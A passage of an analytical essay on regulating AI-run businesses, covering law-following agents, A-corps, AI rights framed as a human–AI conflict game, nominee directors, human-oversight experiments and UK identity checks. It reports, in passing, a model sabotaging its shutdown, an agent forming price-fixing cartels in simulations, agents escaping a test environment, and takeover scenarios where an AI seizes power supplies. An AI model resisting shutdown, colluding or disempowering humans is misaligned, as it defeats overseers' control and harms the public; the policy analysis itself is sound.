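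Forming a company or taking out a loan differs from giving advice because it creates obligations to other people. Someone who relies on a chatbot's bad legal advice mostly harms themselves, and may reasonably prefer free advice to none. If the bicycle company fails, its lender and its mechanics lose money. This is a good reason to treat business acts more strictly, but it is stronger for forming a company with limited liability than for borrowing. A bank can refuse the loan or ask for a guarantee, while a rider hurt by faulty brakes never agreed to deal with such a company. Protectionism is also a less plausible explanation for restricting these acts, because few people make a living as company founders or nominee directors.

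### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Even a cheap rule may be the wrong choice, since a human signature stops an illegal act only if the signer notices it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as people's duties, and require designs that make agents obey them. An agent would be loyal to its user only within the law, so the bicycle agent would refuse if the woman told it to add $30,000 to the shop's sales figures before applying for a loan.

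O'Keefe and colleagues think it has become much easier to get AI agents to follow rules like "take reasonable care", because current models can read statutes and cases in ordinary language. Earlier scholars usually imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, which works badly for rules of this kind. An agent could look up the law, notice when it changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law.

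The proposal prioritizes high-stakes work, especially in government. O'Keefe and colleagues fear "AI henchmen", agents that would carry out unlawful orders that a human official might refuse. The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent in government because legal immunity often protects officials and the state. Outside government, developers and users would still be liable under the proposal, and law-following design would supplement that liability.

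Unlike human approval, this design checks every action before it happens and takes no human time. It also offers an answer to Harari, because an agent built to obey the law would do so without the threat of prison. But current training doesn't reliably produce such an agent. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its simulated business runs. A criminal could also retrain an open model so that it no longer obeys the law.

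A law-following agent would also not protect the lender from an honest business failure. The agent could borrow $50,000 with accurate figures, buy bicycles that nobody wants and leave the company unable to repay, all without breaking a law. Placing a legal duty on the agent would not compensate the lender if the agent owns nothing. Designing agents to follow the law could replace much of a human approver's work, but someone would still have to be responsible for the debts.

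### Which agent did it?

A court has to know which agent acted before it can penalise the agent or its user. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder in 2030 who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's AI and works with cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI visits, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that authorised the change.

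The paper distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification means connecting an agent's action to a human, as a bank does when it checks who its customers are. "Thick" identification means working out which pieces of software share the same goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision.

They think the law needs both because a user can be careful and still not foresee what an agent will do. If a Walmart employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee even if Walmart is also liable, since the employee knew of the plan and could most easily have stopped it. Thick identification matters because without it, penalties can fall on the wrong agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets blamed for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets away with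 it, punishing only one will not deter either.

Software makes this much harder. Agents can copy themselves, work in groups built on several companies' models, exist for only a few minutes, or change piece by piece until nothing of the original is left. It isn't clear what an agent would regard as itself. When Palisade Research tested whether models would resist being shut down, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the researchers told them no other copy existed.

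The proposed solution is the A-corp, the company with a digital certificate that Pearson criticises. Humans own it and AIs run it. The state records its owners, and a sale of the company takes effect only once the state records it. The managing AI can give other agents limited powers, such as authority to buy chains for up to $500.

The A-corp achieves thin identification through its recorded owners. Thick identification is supposed to emerge from competition. The A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its agents need, so its managers would share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose the wrong agents would run out of money. The surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with stable goals and would try to avoid fines.

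This is partly an answer to the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, expecting them to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would make such crime easier to trace. They would make the form mandatory, while Delaware would make its AIC voluntary. To keep agents from moving to lenient countries, they would give access to American markets and computing power only to those that comply.

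But competition takes time, and each A-corp that fails along the way may leave lenders and workers unpaid. The authors also say their scheme can handle agents that care about their copies, if the copies are in the same A-corp. If one program ran the bicycle company and a sister company, each with its own certificate, it would be like the twins who don't mind which of them is caught. The record of owners could reveal the connection if the same human owned both.

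The A-corp proposal also includes a human-only rule, since every A-corp must have identifiable human owners. Arbel and colleagues would reserve ownership for humans and let AI manage, borrow and hire, so their disagreement with supporters of human-only rules is narrower than it appears.

### Rights as a way to keep the peace

In a more radical proposal, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, two of the same scholars, Salib and Goldstein (2026), would let some AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm in their own names. These systems would be about as capable as people, have goals somewhat different from ours, and be strong enough to make a fight with humans risky for both sides. The argument doesn't depend on whether they are conscious.

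Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose system shares 40% of the developer's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The old system cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off or retrained, so it has a reason to resist, and each side has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with illustrative payoffs, in which to "attack" is to try to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, this includes shutting the system down or retraining it.

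| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both sides therefore end up with 1,000 when they could each have had 3,000, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

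A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if dominating the other side is worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain works, because the AI still needs more than 1,000 to stay peaceful, which leaves humans with less than 3,000. Humans would also lose something whenever they honoured the right, and the AI might doubt that they would keep honouring it.

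Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time. If no court would enforce the deal, each side would be tempted to take what it was owed and give nothing back. Enforcement makes keeping the promise the better choice for both, and in the model each earns 3 from every trade. Property rights stop the developer from confiscating the AI's earnings, and the right to sue for harm stops people from making threats instead of offers.

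The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But they could enforce each small trade. After 1,667 trades, each side would have earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, so peace would be the better choice for both.

Peace is still not guaranteed. If either side expects an attack, its best response is to attack too, so both peace and war are stable. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant AI systems the rights early, before the systems become dangerous. By doing so, humans would give up the chance to take everything the systems produce, which would make humans' peaceful intentions easier to believe.

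### Would an AI value future trade?

The result depends on how long both sides expect to trade. Salib and Goldstein don't account for later gains being worth less than early ones, and say that doing so would in general only mean more trades are needed. But that holds only if later gains keep enough of their value. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading ends for good. The two sides can then expect 1,000 trades on average, worth a total of 3,000 to each, so attacking for 5,000 is better. With these payoffs, peace is the better choice only if the chance is below 0.06%. The limit would be ten times higher if each trade were worth 30. An economy with billions of quick trades might easily stay below it, though the chance might be too high for an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month.

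*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) states more generally that conflict is the only equilibrium if an AI expects at least as much from confrontation as from peace. Contract rights help only if they make peace worth more to the AI than confrontation, and in the example with 3,000 from trade they don't.

Even a lasting peace could be on poor terms for humans. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that each side has an even chance of winning and that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% of the original total from war, so both would prefer to divide everything peacefully. But if the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from war and would accept no less in a peace deal. Humans could expect 8% from war and might have to settle for little more.

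The AI must also continue to have a use for something that humans can provide. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. An accountant takes twice as long but charges $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers because its own computing time is too valuable to spend on that work.

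This works only if humans don't use up the resource that the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring humans. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve. Comparative advantage also shows only that some trade is worthwhile, not that human wages would cover food and rent.

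The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade. Those groups would continue to need each other's work for generations. But trade doesn't prevent every conflict even among humans, since Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

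Rights could also make matters worse, because an AI might use its earnings to buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight, make it report how it used its computing power, and punish violations far more heavily than the immediate harm would justify. They would also deny AI systems any right to privacy or to reproduce, since copying could quickly upset the balance. The ban on reproduction answers part of Hoel and Aguirre's worry about copies, though a system strong enough to threaten humanity might ignore it.

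Salib and Goldstein think today's systems are too weak to need these rights, because humans can switch them off. The OpenAI agents' escape from their test environment in July makes that a little less certain. Their argument still gives no strong reason to let the bicycle agent borrow in its own name now, but it gives a better reason not to pass rules that later legislators would struggle to repeal.

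### Legal personhood as an instrument

Other scholars would give AI systems some legal powers without treating them as equals. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes legal personhood as a set of separate rights and duties that lawmakers can combine as needed. It cites researchers at Google DeepMind, who call personhood a "flexible bundle of obligations". A legislature could let an AI system own a bank account, so that a court had something to seize, without letting it vote or marry.

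Brensing would have the AI run an operating company with a limited purpose, inside a holding company that humans control. In the bicycle case, the agent would run the shop, and the woman's holding company could replace the agent or close the shop. Brensing is developing a pilot with European limited companies. This arrangement would need little new law, but it wouldn't do much to bring about the peace that Salib and Goldstein hope for, because the agent would own nothing and the holding company could take whatever the shop earned. The same is true of the A-corp and the AIC, whose owners are entitled to the profits.

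*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes the fictional personhood that companies have from a legal identity closer to a person's. It argues that a stable legal status may encourage advanced AI systems to cooperate, and that courts could balance these systems' rights against those of humans, as they already do when two people's rights conflict.

An AI with rights could object to being switched off, but *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that those rights can give way to safety through a fair procedure. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* adds that temporarily switching off an AI, unlike imprisoning a person, may do it no permanent harm. On this view, an official could stop a dangerous agent immediately and a court could later decide whether to restart it.

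*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further and proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. The harder a right is for humans to withdraw, the more reason an AI has to trust it and keep the peace. But if humans could never withdraw these rights, they would have no lawful way to take computing power from an AI that turned out to be dangerous.

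## Would a required human be answerable, and could the rule be enforced?

Most proposals so far, including several from critics of human-only rules, rely on a human whom a court can reach. Harari wants company leaders who fear prison, Knobel wants a "minimum human" in every company, and Arbel and colleagues want human owners listed on a state record. Such a person is useful only if they can prevent harm or pay for it. The rule can be enforced only if officials, banks or customers can tell when a company has no such person, and if the company can't escape the rule by registering in another country.

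### People who lend their names

Anyone can already hire a director. HMRC, the British tax authority, explains in *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services* that a company's owners can appoint nominee directors and shareholders to make their identities harder to find. The practice is legal, and the public register lists a nominee as an ordinary director. In 2012 the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists linked 28 nominee directors to more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each. Nobody could supervise that many businesses, whether or not software ran them.

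Other nominees are amateurs. Tax Policy Associates' *UK companies with no UK director* (2025) mentions that the true owners of companies recruit people in Britain on Facebook and pay them a small fee. An adviser commenting on the article pointed out that these recruits may have no assets.

The article also has some evidence on whether it matters that the authorities can reach a director. In a random sample of 209,431 active British companies, 17.8% had no director living in the United Kingdom. The researchers treated a false company address as a sign of fraud. False addresses were about 17 times more common among companies with no British director (1.2%) than among the rest (0.07%). Graham Barrow, a fraud investigator, used a different test and found that companies with only foreign directors were over six times more likely to be fraudulent.

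Tax Policy Associates' explanation is that British directors risk fines and, at least in theory, prosecution for filing false information, while foreign directors are "in practice untouchable". But people planning fraud also have good reason to choose or invent a foreign director. If the law required a British director, some of them would hire a local nominee, so the requirement would prevent fewer frauds than the comparison suggests.

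The figures on late paperwork fit the deterrence explanation a little better. Companies with no British director were twice as likely to file their annual confirmation statement (which confirms that their public details are correct) late, but no more likely to file their accounts late. Late accounts bring an automatic penalty for the company wherever its directors live, whereas a late confirmation statement mainly exposes the directors to prosecution.

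British law can sometimes hold a person responsible for the orders they give a nominee. A "shadow director" is someone whose instructions a company's directors usually follow. According to Company Record's *Shadow Directors and the People the Register Doesn't Name*, the Court of Appeal has held that "real influence" over the company's decisions is enough to make someone a shadow director. If the woman in the bicycle case ran a British company through a hired director, she could owe it the same duties as the director. An AI agent could not be a shadow director, because the law applies only to persons. If the hired director took orders from an agent that nobody else controlled, only the hired director would be answerable for them.

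### People who approve what a machine proposes

A nominee may never look at a company's decisions. A rule requiring prior approval at least puts each decision in front of someone, but its value depends on how well that person can catch the machine's mistakes.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people often accept bad advice from software and overrule good advice. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were.

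Newer experiments mostly support Green, though they disagree about how people go wrong. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had scored in a mathematics test. Some could adjust the recommendation they received, which came from a statistical model or another person. These participants were less likely to change a recommendation when its error was large, and the changes they did make were smaller. They never found out how accurate they had been. Someone who approves a loan application is in a similar position, since false figures may take a year to come to light.

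*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment with 528 people. Participants received job descriptions and sets of five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

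Professionals behaved differently in a European Commission experiment. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some had help from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, while others had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

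The professionals followed the two systems equally, but neither very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. The generic AI still shifted their choices against women and Italians. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Wilson's participants, by contrast, relied on the AI too much, but human review did not reliably filter out the biased advice in either experiment.

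*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the bicycle case. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or refuse each action separately, and they approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40%).

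A second group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes when the agent asked. For a third group, an AI model reviewed the actions automatically and let through about 46%.

Human approval stopped most of the unwanted actions, more than Green's argument might lead one to expect, but it was not much better than automatic review. If the bicycle agent overstepped once a week and its supervisor stopped the same share as Yan's first group, the supervisor would still let through about 21 unauthorised acts a year.

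A real supervisor may also have far more to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 cases the request did not make clear what the action would do.

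Some evidence suggests that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who receive algorithmic advice and reports that they often override it and that, in one study, a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Green also cites child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These people had training and, often, information that the software lacked, whereas a director who sees only the agent's own summary has neither advantage.

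The order of work also matters. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that decisions can depend on whether people form their own judgment before or after they see the AI's. A director who had to work out the shop's sales from its bank statements before opening the loan application would be more likely to notice that the agent had added $30,000.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most studies of oversight for using artificial tasks. Participants in the experiments above risked at most a bonus, so a director who may risk prison for signing a false application might check more carefully than they did.

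A field trial could test whether the risk of a penalty makes reviewers catch more errors. Researchers could plant errors in a sample of real loan applications prepared by AI agents and have people review them at a normal working pace. Some reviewers, chosen at random, would lose a large deposit if they approved a false figure. Software would check the same applications. Requiring prior approval would be worthwhile if the reviewers who risked a deposit caught many errors that the software missed. If they did not, the requirement would mainly give the authorities a person to hold responsible.

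### Blame without control

Giving the authorities somebody to blame can itself be harmful. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in highly automated systems and the press coverage that followed. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in business, explains Elish's idea this way: while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

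In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had been watching a phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, which the driver had no power to change.

Requiring every AI-run company to have a compliance officer could have the same result. Suppose the bicycle company paid an officer $30,000 a year but gave them no power to stop the agent. If the agent lied to a lender, prosecutors might find it easiest to charge the officer, while the owner kept the profits. The threat of prison would deter people from taking the job without preventing the lie. Green similarly warns that oversight policies let vendors and government agencies shift responsibility onto junior staff.

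Harari's argument works only if the human at risk is the one who can overrule the agent. A company could formally give its required human that power but make clear that anyone who used it would be replaced.

### A human who cannot pay

A person with full authority may still have too little money to pay for the harm. Suppose the bicycle company's delivery robots create a 2% chance each year of an accident that causes $1,000,000 of harm, and the law makes the company pay whether or not it was careless. The robots would cause other people an average of $20,000 of harm a year. But the company has only $100,000, so it would pay an average of only $2,000 a year.

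Better sensors would cost $5,000 a year and halve the risk. They would prevent $10,000 of harm a year on average, but save the company only $1,000. A company that cared only about profit would not buy them, which is an example of what economists call the judgment-proof problem.

A personally liable nominee director who owns $20,000 would raise the total that the company and the nominee can pay to $120,000. The sensors would then save them $1,200 a year, still far less than the $5,000 they cost. The sensors would pay for themselves only if the company and the nominee stood to lose at least $500,000. The capital rule for Delaware's AIC would therefore change the decision only if it made about that much available to pay a victim. Someone like the promoter in Argentina's bill, who can be released before any robot is on the road, would add nothing to that amount.

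| Who must pay | What a victim with $1,000,000 of harm can collect | Average yearly cost to those who pay, without sensors | The same with sensors | Would they spend $5,000 on sensors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $100,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | No |
| The company and a nominee with $20,000 | $120,000 | $2,400 | $1,200 | No |
| The company, with compulsory insurance for the full amount | $1,000,000 | $20,000 premium | $10,000 premium | Yes, if the insurer lowers the premium |
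| A parent company that can pay in full | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

The premiums in the table leave out the insurer's costs and profit. They also depend on the insurer being able to check whether the robots have better sensors. If the insurer charged $20,000 either way, the company would have no financial reason to buy the better sensors.

A $20,000 premium might force the business to close, but that would not necessarily be bad. Without insurance, other people bear $18,000 a year of the robots' expected accident costs. If the robots earn the company $15,000 a year, they are profitable only because somebody else pays for the accidents.

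Making a parent company liable has the same effect as full insurance if the parent is rich enough. But limited liability normally protects a parent, so a legislature would have to make an exception. An owner with no other assets could avoid the exception by having no parent company, which is a reason to prefer insurance for small businesses.

The nominee's authority may matter more than the nominee's $20,000. A nominee who could overrule the agent would buy the sensors, because the company pays for them and they would reduce the nominee's own expected loss from $400 a year to $200. But the owner would save $4,000 a year by replacing this nominee with one who never asked about sensors. A required human is therefore most likely to make a company careful if they are hard to dismiss or are the owner.

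These calculations are about accidents. Insurance does not usually cover deliberate crimes, so it would do little to stop an agent from inventing sales figures. Threatening a required human with prison might still be useful there. A required human might also help victims get paid, depending on how much of their court awards people collect from the directors of small failed companies. If they usually collect little, a human-only rule should not rely on the human's savings to compensate victims.

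### What Britain's identity checks catch

Registries can most easily check whether a named person exists. Britain began doing this for company officers on 18 November 2025. A new company cannot register until its directors have verified their identity, and the people who control it must do so within 14 days, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). They can verify it with a passport or driving licence, or by answering security questions. *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force* explains that each person then receives a personal code, which they must use for every company role they hold.

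The checks have covered most of the register quickly. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements by 11 November 2026 and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement. Companies House says the process has led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people who control companies.

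Some of the companies that have not complied may have directors who do not exist. Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* found 52,397 companies that were materially overdue with their annual filing on 1 September 2026 but had not been a year earlier. By 19 September, 13,401 had filed. Of the rest, 33,675 had at least one director with no sign of having verified their identity. Shareflo sells software for managing companies, so it benefits from interest in the subject. It accepts that the figures do not prove fraud in any particular case. Some of these companies may have stopped trading.

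Officials still have to act on what they find. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that Companies House sent 983,000 warning letters between November 2025 and May 2026, and that its fines cannot exceed £2,000. In September 2026 the Insolvency Service secured its first convictions for breaking the new rules, against three directors. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) lists fines of £80, £166 and £307. With costs and surcharges, each director had to pay between £197 and £515.

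The largest fine, £515, went to Marc Dillon, who had verified his own identity but had not stopped an unverified colleague from acting as a director. This matters for AI-run companies because it shows that a court can punish a director for failing to control somebody else. But a fine of that size would not deter a company that earned thousands of pounds by breaking the rule.

For AI-run companies, the checks work best against an agent that invents a director or steals a name, as in Knobel's example of the shoe business. They also make it easier to find a nominee with 770 companies, since that person should use the same code for each. Companies House has also gained access to the UK's National Fraud Database, which may help officials spot known fraudsters (Liang, 2026).

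### What the checks miss

Verifying someone's identity does not show who makes a company's decisions. The woman in the bicycle case could verify her identity in a few minutes, give her personal code to the agent and never look at the business again. Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* argues that disputes about British ownership records are usually about whether the named person really has control, and seldom about a false identity. In a House of Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a peer complained that undisclosed nominee shareholders could still hide the people behind them.

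The people who control a company can also hide behind other companies. Spotlight on Corruption notes that the government has set no date for checking limited partnerships, companies that serve as directors, or the officers of companies that control others. Transparency International UK found 65,000 firms that named an offshore company as their controller, which in most cases apparently broke the rules on beneficial ownership.

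Banks can see more than a registry can. A bank that believes a human director approves each payment could notice that the director never logs in, or that approvals arrive within a second at all hours. But it cannot easily tell whether a person or an agent typed the director's password. Lawyers and other professionals may also help. Solicitors Journal's *Companies House and the architecture of financial crime* predicts that they will have to check whether a company's directors have verified their identity.

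The user of a crypto wallet avoids these checks until they want ordinary money. An exchange that converts crypto into dollars will usually ask for identification, and a landlord or a bicycle wholesaler may refuse to take crypto. An agent that sells software for crypto and spends it on computing power might rarely face such a check.

Regulators have already pursued organisations of this kind. The founders of bZeroX, a crypto trading platform, transferred it to a blockchain organisation, or DAO, partly because they hoped this would put it beyond regulators' reach. In 2022 the founders agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission also sued the organisation itself, Ooki DAO, and delivered the court papers through the help chat on its website. Nobody appeared in its defence, and in 2023 a court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down the website.

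The regulator succeeded against people it could identify and a website it could shut down, but the U.S. government had less success when the target was only code. In 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that makes crypto payments hard to trace. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not treat the program's unchangeable parts as anyone's property. A country that banned ownerless agents might be able to stop them from hiring staff and renting shops, but not from running on a blockchain.

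An audit could show how well a human-only rule would work for ordinary companies. Officials could choose several thousand verified directors at random, ask them what their companies do and who instructs them, and compare the answers with bank and login records. If nearly all of them understood and controlled their businesses, the existing checks might be enough. If many were nominees, identity checks alone could not enforce a rule requiring human control.

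### Would a ban send AI-run companies abroad?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez predict that a ban would drive AI-run businesses abroad. But registering a company in another country is much easier than moving the business itself, so a ban could lead these businesses to register abroad without moving their operations.

The law of the place where a company was formed normally governs its internal affairs, such as who may manage it and whether its owners must pay its debts. American states apply this rule to one another's companies, and English courts apply it to foreign ones. If Ohio banned AI managers only in companies formed there, a Wyoming LLC managed by an AI agent could still sell bicycles in Ohio, though it would have to obey Ohio's laws on wages, safety and consumer protection.

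Ohio could respond by requiring companies from elsewhere to have a human director before they can register to do business in the state. States already require such companies to register if they do regular business there. A company that fails to register usually cannot sue in the state's courts until it does, although its contracts remain valid. Because the Constitution limits burdens on trade between states, the requirement would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it applied equally to Ohio's own companies.

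Countries can go further and refuse to recognise a foreign company's legal form. In 2021 a Munich court refused to treat a British company as a limited company because it was run from Germany, so its owner lost limited liability. Before Brexit, EU law would have protected the company. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice stopped the Netherlands from imposing its own rules on minimum capital and directors' liability on a British company that did its business there. If one EU country allowed AI-run companies, the others would probably need a strong public-interest reason to refuse them.

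Refusing to recognize a foreign company is a threat only if the company has owners. The woman in the bicycle case would become personally liable for the company's debts, but Bayern's LLC has no members to hold liable. Its creditors might be worse off, because they could lose the only legal person they could sue. Denying such a company a bank account would be a better way to keep it out.

Since 2022, Britain has required overseas entities that own British property to register and appoint a regulated British agent to verify who owns them. According to Marks & Clerk, directors of overseas companies registered in the UK must now also verify their identity. Tax Policy Associates proposes extending the agent requirement to British companies with no British director. It notes that Australia, Canada and Singapore require a local director, while several tax havens require a local agent.

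The same study provides the best evidence that registrations do move between countries. If its sample is representative, about 900,000 British companies have no director in Britain. Many of their founders presumably chose Britain because forming a company there is cheap and easy. A country that admitted AI-run companies without conditions might attract founders in the same way, even if most of their customers were elsewhere.

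Founders could probably avoid a ban in one state by registering somewhere else. Laws for blockchain organisations, for example, spread quickly. In 2021 Wyoming allowed an LLC to organise itself as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) and leave its management to a program on a blockchain. Tennessee and the Marshall Islands passed laws for DAOs in 2022, and Utah followed in 2023.

Companies registered under Wyoming's law were still subject to other regulators, however, and state registration did not entitle them to sell digital tokens to the public. American CryptoFed became the first DAO to register under the law in July 2021. By November the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, was trying to block the registration of the company's tokens.

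Wyoming added a second form in 2024, for nonprofit associations with at least 100 members. Members of Uniswap, one of the largest DAOs, voted in 2025 to adopt it. Uniswap had already operated for years without this form, and the new law gave it a way to make contracts, pay taxes and protect its members from liability. This supports part of Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's argument, that a recognised form can bring an organisation under the law. It is weaker evidence that a ban would drive organisations out, because Uniswap had members and money to protect, and an ownerless agent might not.

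The number of companies that register under such laws is a poor measure of migration, because forming an LLC in Wyoming costs only about $100 and a company that never trades counts as much as one with a thousand customers. It would be better to measure customers' purchases. If one state introduced a human-only rule, researchers could compare how much its residents bought from AI-run companies elsewhere before and after the change, and do the same in a similar state without the rule. They would first need a way to identify those companies, but an ordinary LLC does not have to disclose that software runs it.

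Leaving would be much harder for some businesses than for others. A company that sells automated trading advice for crypto could register in the Marshall Islands and keep all its customers. The bicycle company could register there too, but its mechanics, stock and workshop would stay where they are, within reach of the local courts.

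## How a human-only rule could be drafted

Local courts have jurisdiction over the bicycle company's workshop, but they can't enforce a human-only rule until lawmakers have decided which act requires a human, what that person must do and what happens if nobody does it. Existing laws offer several models, though few deal with forming companies or borrowing money.

### Wills, votes and oaths

England's Wills Act 1837, which is still in force, lets somebody else sign a will for the person making it, provided they do so "in his presence and by his direction". The law therefore reserves the decision for the person making the will, but not the act of signing. UETA and E-SIGN, the American statutes that let software make contracts, both exclude wills.

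Voting and marriage can also involve a stand-in. British voters may appoint a proxy, who must also be eligible to vote. Montana lets some people, including members of the armed forces, marry through proxies when neither partner can attend. Sworn testimony is stricter. In American federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence require witnesses to give "an oath or affirmation to testify truthfully" before they testify, and nobody else can give it for them.

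If the woman in the bicycle case decides to form a company and tells her AI agent to file the papers, the agent's job resembles that of the person who signs a will for someone else. The comparison is less useful for daily business, because the agent might make 40 decisions a day and could not run the shop if she had to be present for each one.

### Recent laws on AI at work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, protects people who get work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under the directive, any decision to suspend or end a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. The directive covers platforms based anywhere if people do the work in the EU, so a platform run by an AI agent could not avoid it by registering outside the EU.

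The directive also requires platforms to give the staff who oversee and evaluate their software the training and authority to overrule it, and bars platforms from dismissing them for doing so. A similar protection would help a compliance officer whose employer threatens to replace anyone who stops the agent. However, the directive does not expressly extend its protection to the person who decides whether to end an account.

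Illinois has reserved a whole service, therapy, for humans. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 August 2025, requires anyone who offers therapy to the public to have it "conducted by an individual who is a licensed professional". The Act combines all four kinds of human involvement by requiring a human to hold the licence, talk to the client, approve any treatment plan that AI drafts and take full responsibility for the AI's other work, such as scheduling and preparing notes.

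The Illinois General Assembly exempted self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and set a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. A later bill, HB 5003, would add a limited exemption for research.

The California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025) would have provided that an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, and the veto stood. HR Dive reports that he shared the concern behind the bill but objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", which it would have imposed even on businesses that used harmless tools.

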